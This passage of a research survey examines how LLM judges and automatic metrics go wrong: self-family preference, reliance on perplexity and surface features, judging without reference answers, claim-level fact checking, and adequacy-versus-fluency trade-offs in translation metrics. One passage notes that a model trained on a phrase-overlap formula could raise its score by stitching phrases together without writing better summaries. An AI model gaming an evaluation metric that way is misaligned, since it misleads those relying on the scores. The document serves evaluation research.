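*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to families of models. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. The paper compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because Qwen wrote the best answers and its judge could have favoured them for their quality alone. On average, answers received 55.1% of the available support from their own family's judge and 48.3% from the other judges.

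Answers from a judge's own model family were also much more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. In a regression that already controlled for length, style and estimated quality, adding likelihood cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that likelihood caused that share of the effect, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to be favored by the judge. Adding human verdicts to the regression on a smaller set left the effect almost unchanged (0.370 before, 0.382 after), so it does not seem to arise because people also considered those answers better, though the two annotators agreed only moderately.

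Other results suggest that likelihood explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and a judge's preferences. The judge's bias towards answers in English remained when the perplexities were equal.

Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured by an unrelated model, the Zephyr family's later stories were 24% to 25% less surprising per token. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The study was small, and its data don't rule out growth of about five points on the most dissimilar pairs. One Zephyr model erred toward unpredictable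 text instead. When asked which text was "more creative", it chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

The judges in these three studies are all small or about two years old, so the results don't show whether the best judges of late 2026 still reward predictable text.

### Perplexity against detailed instructions

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared how well perplexity alone and three prompts predict human ratings across 34 criteria from eight datasets. One prompt asked for a general quality score, one named the criterion, and one defined it and described every score level.

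The detailed descriptions helped little. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human judgments was 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion and 0.469 with the full description. Smaller models gained more, with Llama 3 8B's correlation rising from 0.294 to 0.352.

On criteria concerned with how a text presents its content, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.44 for prompting. The 0.51 is fragile because it includes a correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness, which would be very surprising unless there were only a few ratings. Murugadoss and colleagues list seven of these criteria separately. Without harmlessness, the other six average 0.47 for perplexity and 0.42 for the detailed prompt. If readability (0.73 against 0.34) is also excluded, the two averages are about equal.

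Perplexity was almost useless for predicting groundedness, or whether a reply rests on the information supplied. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.11 across four open models, while prompting the same models gave 0.10 to 0.30. Perplexity therefore can't replace a judge for every quality. If a judge predicts readability ratings no better than perplexity does, its agreement with people is weak evidence that it followed the instructions. A judge that clearly beats perplexity on groundedness must be using something else.

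### Surface baselines

Murugadoss and colleagues used perplexity as a surface baseline, a simple predictor based only on features such as length or wording. If a surface baseline matches the human labels as well as an evaluator does, the evaluator's agreement with those labels doesn't show that it assessed the quality it was supposed to score.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, applied this test to trained metrics. In their example, some chat replies are professionally written and the rest are ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would match people's quality ratings very well on that set, but it would be no help on a set where every reply was grammatical. They call a feature spurious if its correlation with human scores disappears on a suitably constructed test set.

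The main baseline for faithfulness was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. A summary that copies one run of 12 words and another of 4 has a density of 8. Copied passages are usually faithful, but an unfaithful summary can have the same density as a faithful one.

On SummEval, density correlated with the experts' consistency ratings about as well as DAE, a metric trained to detect unsupported content, and significantly better than FactCC, another such metric. DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with the human ratings. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the human ratings.

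Results for dialogue were similar. On one set of conversations, perplexity and length together predicted human quality ratings significantly better than any of three trained metrics, although neither feature depends on what the other speaker said. On another set, the best trained metric had a correlation of 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with length.

Noise lowers correlations, and only the human ratings are noisy, so a higher correlation with density than with human ratings is not conclusive by itself. Ranking summarisation systems gives stronger evidence. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people about which of two systems was more faithful. The last column covers only systems that were faithful and copied little.

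| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of summary words found in the article) | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among systems that copied similar amounts, neither density nor the trained metrics were useful. All of them did worse than chance, though these figures are imprecise because the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

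Durmus and colleagues built the metric in the last row. They trained one part of a network to predict faithfulness and another to predict density from the same internal representation, while adjusting that representation to make density harder to predict. The metric's correlation with density was 0.28. It got 59.2% of the last group right, compared with 27.7% for the same network without the adjustment. The improvement seems to come from removing information about density, but 59.2% is still a poor result.

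A surface baseline can also show where an LLM judge is worth its cost. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) compared how well a Gemini 1.5 Flash judge and word-overlap formulas, including ROUGE-1, which counts single words, correlated with human ratings of summary relevance across systems. Their own formula rewards a summary for sharing the source's most distinctive phrases and penalises length.

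| Measure | SummEval news | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Distinctive phrases | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini judge and ROUGE-1 combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On news, adding the judge to ROUGE-1 raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.91. On scientific papers it added almost nothing, and on government reports it lowered the correlation. The sets of papers and reports each cover only 12 systems and 18 documents, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, someone who had tested the judge only on SummEval would have greatly overestimated its usefulness on long documents.

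### Holding fluency fixed

When an evaluator correlates with both accuracy and fluency, a partial correlation estimates how much of its link to accuracy remains among texts of equal fluency. With J for the judge's scores, A for accuracy and F for fluency, the formula is:

r(J, A with F fixed) = (r(J,A) − r(J,F) × r(A,F)) / √((1 − r(J,F)²) × (1 − r(A,F)²))

Suppose a judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.50 with true accuracy and 0.80 with fluency, and the two qualities correlate at 0.60. A judge that scored only fluency, with some noise, would correlate with accuracy at 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. Controlling for fluency, the partial correlation between the judge's scores and true accuracy is (0.50 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.04. Fluency therefore accounts for almost all of the 0.50 correlation.

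If density and DAE both correlate with the human ratings at 0.38, a rough calculation from the figures for DAE puts its correlation with those ratings at about 0.15 once density is held fixed. DAE therefore seems to detect something besides copying, but not much. Density also keeps a correlation of about 0.15 when DAE is held fixed, so the trained metric doesn't make the simple one redundant.

Partial correlations need a lot of data. With 100 texts, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.16 to 0.24. If the fluency ratings are noisy, the formula removes only part of fluency's influence, and the judge will usually look better than it should. The formula also assumes roughly linear relationships, so it can miss fluency's effect on a judge that penalises only very clumsy text.

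### Surface baselines for the labels

Human annotators may also favor surface features. Hosking's annotators, for example, reported fewer errors in assertive answers. Chen and colleagues tested for this in five public sets of labels by training simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting, counts of hedging words and short sequences of characters. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers with one marked as better, so random guessing would be right half the time.

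The predictors chose the preferred answer in 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. They were right on 62.4% of pairs in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which test the models that score outputs during training, and on 54.7% in RM-Bench. (The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no comparable figure.)

RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers to prevent this, but the limit overcorrected. In the released data, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which came closest to chance, includes each answer in three styles, so style is a much weaker clue.

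Chen and colleagues argue that showing the predictor two answers at once reveals a problem that single answers hide. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compare a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 for single MT-Bench answers with a raw accuracy of 67.4% for pairs. The chance-corrected agreement for pairs is 0.35, which is only slightly higher, and on RewardBench it is lower for pairs than for single answers (0.25 against 0.30). It still makes sense to test labels in the format the judge will see.

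Predictors trained on one set also did much worse on another, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.16 and 0.11 in the two combinations the researchers could test. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore specific to one set, so anyone who builds a new set needs to repeat the test.

A judge's agreement with human labels is easier to interpret when compared with the agreement that surface features alone achieve. If a judge matches 75% of human votes, surface features match 67% and a second person matches 80%, the judge has covered 8 of the 13 points between surface features and the second person. Checking the judge separately on the pairs that the surface predictor gets wrong also helps. A judge that relies on the same features will do badly on those pairs, while one that assesses the answers should still do fairly well.

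### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* went further and withheld the answer altogether. Its classifiers used only the written criterion, such as a requirement to name a suitable drug and the correct starting dose, to predict whether a Qwen 2.5 7B judge had passed the answer. They did better than chance on health conversations and research questions, with some scores above 0.8 even after adjusting for unequal numbers of passes and fails.

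The judge may still have taken the answers into account. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would fail more answers on the harder ones, so a criterion's text would help predict that judge's verdicts too. Training the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts would show how much of the predictability comes from difficulty.

A follow-up experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and changing the answer. For each of 493 conversations, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of the conversations. As with the reversed criteria, the model that wrote the answers was small, so mistakes in them may explain some of the failures.

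### When a surface feature is part of quality

A correlation with a surface feature isn't always a fault. Misspelled text is both improbable and worse, longer answers may be more complete, and copying from the source makes a summary more likely to be faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether MT-Bench's votes contain a flaw or people simply like longer answers.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that were less predictable but equally good. Making the model choose its words more randomly lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs. But when they rated four of those pairs without knowing which story was which, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence and the others scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the less predictable stories contradicted itself about whether a river existed. Across eight pairs, including four made by another method, they preferred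 the more predictable story in six, so a judge that penalised the less predictable stories would often have agreed with them.

Whether an evaluator can legitimately rely on a feature depends mainly on the criterion. Predictable wording is close to what people mean by readability, but it is not part of factual accuracy. When the answer is less obvious, the best evidence is a comparison with careful human ratings. In Stureborg's results, GPT-4's fluency ratings varied with perplexity about as much as the experts' did, which gives no reason for concern, but its coherence ratings varied with perplexity far more than the experts' did. Such a comparison requires labels from people who actually checked the quality in question.

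Gigant and colleagues point out that a program could score highly on their formula by stitching together the source's most distinctive phrases. They don't consider this a serious problem, because such a summary would score poorly on measures of other qualities, such as fluency. That seems reasonable when the formula is used to compare systems that weren't built to score well on it. Training a model on the formula alone would be much riskier, since the model could raise its score without writing better summaries.

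## Scoring factual accuracy without the evidence

An evaluator with no source, correct answer or relevant knowledge will still return an accuracy score if asked for one. It must base the score on something else, such as how plausible the answer sounds.

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that they didn't settle the question. An LLM judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, perhaps because declining to guess looks responsible. The same judge flagged the error once it could read the passages.

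### Word overlap as a measure of accuracy

ROUGE and BERTScore measure how similar a text is to a reference, usually a human-written summary, but a false sentence can be very similar to a true one.

The simplest version of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Suppose the reference is "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989". A summary that changes only the year to 1991 contains six of the seven words and scores 0.86. "It was late 1989 when the Berlin barrier opened" has the right year but contains only three of the words, so it scores 0.43. With a 60-word reference, one wrong year would lower the score by less than 0.02.

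BERTScore gives more credit for paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This helps with "barrier" and "opened". It doesn't help with the year, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, and years occur in similar contexts. If "1989" and "1991" have a similarity of 0.9 and the other six words match perfectly, the wrong summary scores 6.9/7, or 0.99.

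*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) compared automatic scores with human ratings of very short news summaries. ROUGE and BERTScore correlated very weakly (below 0.20) with both faithfulness and factual accuracy. The best measure was an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. It correlated moderately with faithfulness (0.40 to 0.59) and weakly with factual accuracy (0.20 to 0.39). That gap is unsurprising, since checking a summary against the article can reveal that it is unfaithful but often can't establish whether an added detail is true.

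The link also depends on how much the summaries copy. *FEQA* (2020) reports a weak correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, and no significant correlation on XSum, where summaries use more of their own wording. Overlap scores can even fall as summaries improve. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces suspect names and figures in a summary. It made summaries more faithful overall, but both ROUGE and BERTScore fell slightly. (The paper used those scores only to check fluency and coverage of the main content, which is easier to defend.)

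### Judges with and without the correct answer

An LLM judge can draw on what it learned in training. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how far a judge can rely on that knowledge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators, who had the reference answers, marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, counting any response with a mistake as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

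Five of the models then judged the responses with different references in the prompt. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judges and annotators on the questions GPT-4o answered correctly. The last two columns separate the questions the judge itself answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Reference in the prompt | All | Judge had been right | Judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
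| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, judges were poor at marking questions they couldn't answer. A correct reference recovered much of the loss, and it mattered much less whether a person or GPT-4o had written it. A small judge with a human reference could beat GPT-4o without one. A reference the judge writes itself is a poor substitute. In the task of choosing the correct response from a pair, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references for questions it couldn't solve.

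Reference answers need checking too. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 answers were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran a two-stage study in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in its prompt. Judges without a reference tended to pass incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations generally supported the changes. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often verdicts typically change. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar generosity in graded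 scores, with the ratings of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale.

Missing evidence can also make a judge too harsh. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, of which about a fifth were correct. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, and its kappa was 0.557. Giving judges eight retrieved passages couldn't replace the key, because some questions were about medians and extremes across the whole literature. Since a judge without the evidence can be either too lenient or too harsh, subtracting a fixed amount for leniency won't correct its scores.

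A reference is most useful when a question has one right answer. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing to check against. Showing the judge both the reference and the article removed 82% of the precision gained by showing the article alone. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

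### Marking questions the judge cannot answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of why judging and answering are linked. A question has k possible answers. The judge privately chooses one, is right with probability c, and accepts a response only if it matches. It therefore accepts a correct response with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is:

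½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four options and a judge that is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts 70% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and the formula gives 0.8. A judge that is right 25% of the time is guessing, and the formula gives 0.5. The real figure may be lower, because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and a judge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. The formula doesn't apply when a judge has outside evidence or can use a simple check, such as noticing that the units are wrong.

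In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, judges performed at chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate science. The researchers also warn that a judge can seem better than it is if some questions are easier than others. A judge that passed every response to an easy-looking question and failed every response to a hard-looking one would beat chance without reading any of them. Comparing correct and wrong responses to the same question removes this advantage.

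A judge model may accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen models mark wrong answers to grade-school maths problems. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of these answers. When it had to give its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, although the wrong answer was still in view. The judge could solve about 93% of those problems by itself, so seeing a finished answer apparently kept it from using that ability.

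This seems compatible with GPT-4o's poor results when it used its own answers as references, because those results concern questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve. Committing to its own answer first protects a judge from a persuasive wrong answer, but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. The link between answering and judging may also be weaker than the model implies. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the research on that link as inconsistent.

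### Expert fields

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read pairs of answers to 25 questions in its field, chose the better answer overall, and answered two narrower questions about each pair. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
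|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, overall preference | 64% | 60% |
| The same, with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other, overall preference | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts, accuracy | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts, clarity | 55% | 70% |

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised details that followed the prompt. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could absorb.

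The figures for accuracy and clarity are fragile. Each field had fifty narrower questions spread over five categories, or about ten per category, so the difference between 56% and 80% amounts to two or three questions. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), newer models' grading of a Polish legal exam still diverged substantially from the examiners'.

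Evidence can make up for some missing expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people without specialist legal training marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.88). An LLM judge accepted about 3% of the answers they considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered correct. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but lacked detail, so the judge was partly scoring completeness.

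### Checking a text claim by claim

A single accuracy score doesn't show which statements the evaluator checked, or whether it checked any. Claim-level checking makes this visible. The best-known version, FActScore, dates from 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Split the text into short claims that can each be true or false.
2. Find evidence for each claim, in a supplied source or through a search.
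3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it.
4. Combine the decisions, usually as the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose the source passage says that East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and that crowds forced it open on 9 November 1989 after Günter Schabowski announced open borders at a press conference. A model writes: "The Berlin Wall, built in 1961, fell on 9 November 1991 after Günter Schabowski, a former journalist, announced open borders at a press conference."

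| Claim | Passage | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall dates from 1961 | supports it | yes |
| It fell on 9 November | supports it | yes |
| It fell in 1991 | contradicts it | no |
| Schabowski announced open borders at a press conference | supports it | yes |
| Schabowski was a former journalist | doesn't cover it | yes |

The passage supports three of the five claims, so the faithfulness score is 0.6. Four of the five are true, so the factual accuracy is 0.8. Reporting the 0.6 as factual accuracy mislabels the score, even though every judgement about whether the passage supports a claim was correct.

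The two scores can also differ in the other direction. If the passage gave 1991, the model's sentence would gain a supported claim and its faithfulness score would rise to 0.8, but the sentence would be no more accurate. Searching more widely makes support a better sign of truth, but only to the extent that the search finds reliable evidence. A true claim about the median efficiency of a type of solar cell will look unsupported if nobody has published that median.

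The score also depends on how the checker splits the text. If it treats "fell on 9 November 1991" as one false claim, the text scores 2/4 instead of 3/5. If the model adds five safe statements that the evidence supports, such as that Berlin is in Germany, its score rises from 3/5 to 8/10 even though the year is still wrong. A text containing only "The Berlin Wall was in Berlin" scores 1.0.

The score measures precision, the share of a text's claims that have support, but ignores recall, the share of the important facts that the text includes. To measure recall, someone has to list those facts for each question. If the list for a question about the fall of the Berlin Wall is the year, the press conference and the crowds at the crossings, the answer "The Berlin Wall was in Berlin" has a recall of zero. A plain average also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score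 no more than a wrong middle name.

### How accurate the checkers are

Most of the judging happens in the third step, which is far from reliable. Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that labels individual claims as supported or unsupported by a source. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source beat the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

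Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set in advance. They say most of the numerical predictions from their theory of evaluators failed. But the comparison with and without the source is a direct measurement, so it doesn't depend on that theory.

Errors at this rate compress the final scores. If a checker passes 79% of supported claims and 21% of unsupported ones, and p is the true share of supported claims, the average measured score is:

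0.79 × p + 0.21 × (1 − p)

A text with 90% of its claims supported scores about 0.73, and one with 50% scores 0.50, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 23. A text with every claim supported averages 0.79. With a sample of human-labelled claims, one can estimate the two rates and reverse the formula, but this assumes the rates are the same for every system. If the checker more readily passes unsupported claims that sound authoritative, the corrected scores will still favour the system that writes them.

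Smaller checkers can work well under narrower conditions. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small entailment model that links each claim to its evidence. On text that stayed close to its source, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their source, its balanced accuracy was only 0.522. The LLM judge kept 98% of its recall when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, so the second step can supply a short extract, provided it contains the relevant passages.

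### Swapping the source

Scoring each summary twice, once with its own article and once with an unrelated one, shows whether a faithfulness score depends on the source at all. The summary is the same both times, so its grammar and length can't explain a difference. The unrelated article should support almost nothing in the summary, so a faithfulness score should fall close to the bottom of the scale. If the average only falls from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 5, nearly all of the score comes from something other than the article.

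Kumar and colleagues ran a version of this test with a plausible but wrong document of the same length. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. These alarms were false only when measured against the original source. A judge that compares the answer with the document it is given should flag more errors when that document is wrong.

The test is easy to pass with an unrelated article. A judge could pass by detecting a topic mismatch, such as a summary that mentions Berlin paired with an article about football. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores might also pass, because a summary is usually more predictable after its own article. A harder test keeps the right article but changes one fact in it, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, from 1989 to 1991. A summary that says 1989 is then unfaithful to the article but still true, so its faithfulness score should fall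 and its factual accuracy score should not.

In Krumdick's results, judges given the reference for a different question had an overall kappa of 0.50, close to the 0.46 they had with no reference, so they seem to have mostly ignored it. Some judges also detected that an edited reference was wrong and marked the response correctly. Both behaviours are sensible when the criterion is factual accuracy, but a judge that did the same when asked about faithfulness would be scoring the wrong quality.

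Another way to test a judge is to keep the question and swap the answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its judges three control answers for each case: the correct solution, the correct solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The second control is competent legal writing about the wrong case. If that answer scores well above the restated facts, the judge is probably rewarding legal style.

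## How the choice of systems decides which quality a metric gets credit for

Even an evaluator with all the evidence it needs can get credit for the wrong quality, because its agreement with people depends on which systems' outputs researchers compare. Suppose annotators give three translation systems penalty points for errors in meaning and in language, then rank the systems by their totals.

| System | Meaning | Language | Total |
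|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

A metric that detects only errors of meaning ranks the systems exactly as people do, while one that detects only errors of language ranks them in reverse. Swapping the two columns of penalties swaps these results, although neither metric has changed. Machine translation is a good field for studying this effect because professional translators have marked individual errors in the output of many systems.

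### How translators mark errors

Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, annotators compare a translation with its source, highlight each error, and give it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard way to turn these marks into scores. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A segment, usually a sentence, gets 25 points if it is too garbled to mark. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better.

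The marks also yield separate scores for adequacy (how fully a translation conveys the source's meaning) and fluency. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) counted mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated words against adequacy, and awkward style and errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation against fluency.

If a German source says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the translation "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991" would probably lose 5 adequacy points and no fluency points. "The Berlin Wall did fell in 1989" would lose no adequacy points and either 1 or 5 fluency points, depending on how serious the annotator considers the error. Some categories are harder to classify. A wrong term counts against adequacy in the English–Spanish data, but a term that doesn't suit its context counts against fluency in the other language pairs.

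### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually want a metric to tell them which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore proposed scoring metrics by pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs on which the metric and people prefer the same system / all pairs

Thirteen systems form 78 pairs, and random guessing would order about half of them correctly. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart two systems are, so it is less sensitive to outliers than Pearson's correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and metrics. On 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2 correlated with human ratings at 0.92. Without the two systems that people rated far below the rest, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2's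 scores separated those two systems from the rest but were no help in ranking the other 20.

Adding systems can also make metrics look worse. Freitag and colleagues found an average Kendall correlation of 0.64 between metrics and MQM scores for English–German machine translations. When they added human translations to the comparison, the correlation fell to 0.12 because the metrics did not reflect the annotators' clear preference for the human translations.

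Pairwise accuracy also depends on which systems are compared. In the example with systems A, B and C, one metric has a pairwise accuracy of 100% and the other 0%, and swapping the columns swaps these figures.

### Why adequacy and fluency conflict

It matters which quality a metric detects because the more adequate system is not always the more fluent one. Flamich and colleagues explain why with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

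To make the argument general, the paper defines naturalness as a property of everything a system writes. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could tell its output from text originally written in the target language. A system that ignored its input and printed random English newspaper sentences would therefore be perfectly natural, although its output would be useless as translation. The paper defines A(N) as the highest accuracy any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at N or above.

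Raising N rules out some systems and never admits new ones, so A(N) can't rise. It could stay flat, in which case accuracy and naturalness wouldn't conflict. The curve falls only if the most accurate possible system is less than perfectly natural. Flamich and colleagues argue that this is almost always true, because what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on the source language, and the most accurate translations from German would match ordinary English only by coincidence. The conflict applies to a system's output as a whole, but many individual sentences have a translation that is both accurate and natural.

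In the MQM scores from WMT's 2024 competition, adequacy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems, but among the best systems, better adequacy tended to come with worse fluency. Some of this pattern would appear even if the two qualities didn't conflict, because a system with mediocre adequacy can only reach the top group if its fluency is very good. Unbabel's entry is stronger evidence of a conflict. Its developers had clearly optimised it for COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, and it led the automatic rankings. Its adequacy was strong but its fluency suffered, and people preferred other systems.

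### Which quality decides the human ranking

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two qualities disagree in five WMT test sets. The last two columns show how often a ranking by one quality alone matched the overall human ranking.

| Test set | Pairs ranked in opposite order | Adequacy matches overall | Fluency matches overall |
|---|---|---|---|
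| English–German 2023 | 17 of 66 (26%) | 98% | 76% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 35 of 105 (33%) | 97% | 70% |
| English–German 2024 | 38 of 136 (28%) | 88% | 85% |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 23 of 78 (29%) | 96% | 74% |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 20 of 78 (26%) | 100% | 74% |
| Average | 28% | 96% | 76% |

The 76% for fluency comes mostly from pairs in which one system is better on both qualities, which make up about 72% of all pairs. The better system in such a pair must also have the better total, so a ranking by either quality automatically gets the pair right. On the pairs where the qualities disagreed, the overall ranking matched adequacy 86% of the time and fluency 14%.

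Adequacy dominates partly because annotators mark accuracy errors as more severe than fluency errors. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. Shayegh and colleagues accept this as the translators' expert opinion and call its effect intrinsic. The other cause, which they call extrinsic, is that the systems in the comparison may differ more in adequacy than in fluency.

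To isolate the extrinsic part, they divide the variation between systems' average scores by the variation among the segments of each system. Making every fluency error five times as costly would multiply both parts of this ratio by 25 and leave it unchanged. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the weights alone don't explain adequacy's dominance. (Inconsistent marking of fluency errors could also lower the second figure, since it adds variation among segments.)

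### Most translation metrics lean towards adequacy

Shayegh and colleagues found that most translation metrics favor accurate meaning over fluency, the opposite of the usual worry that an evaluator rewards fluent text regardless of its meaning. The table averages their results over the five test sets. BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference. COMET and MetricX are trained metrics, and CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference.

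| Ranking | Sides with adequacy when the qualities disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human ranking | 86% | 100% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% |
| chrF | 71% | 76% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
| Perplexity under Gemma 3 | 38% | 81% |
| Metric trained only on fluency errors | 22% | 84% |

The middle column is only a rough guide to what a metric detects, because noise moves the figures towards 50%. A metric that the researchers trained only on adequacy errors agreed with the adequacy ranking in 65% of these cases, less often than BLEU did. The figures also vary a lot between test sets. MetricX-24 agreed with the adequacy ranking on 94% of the disputed English–German pairs in 2023 and 42% in 2024.

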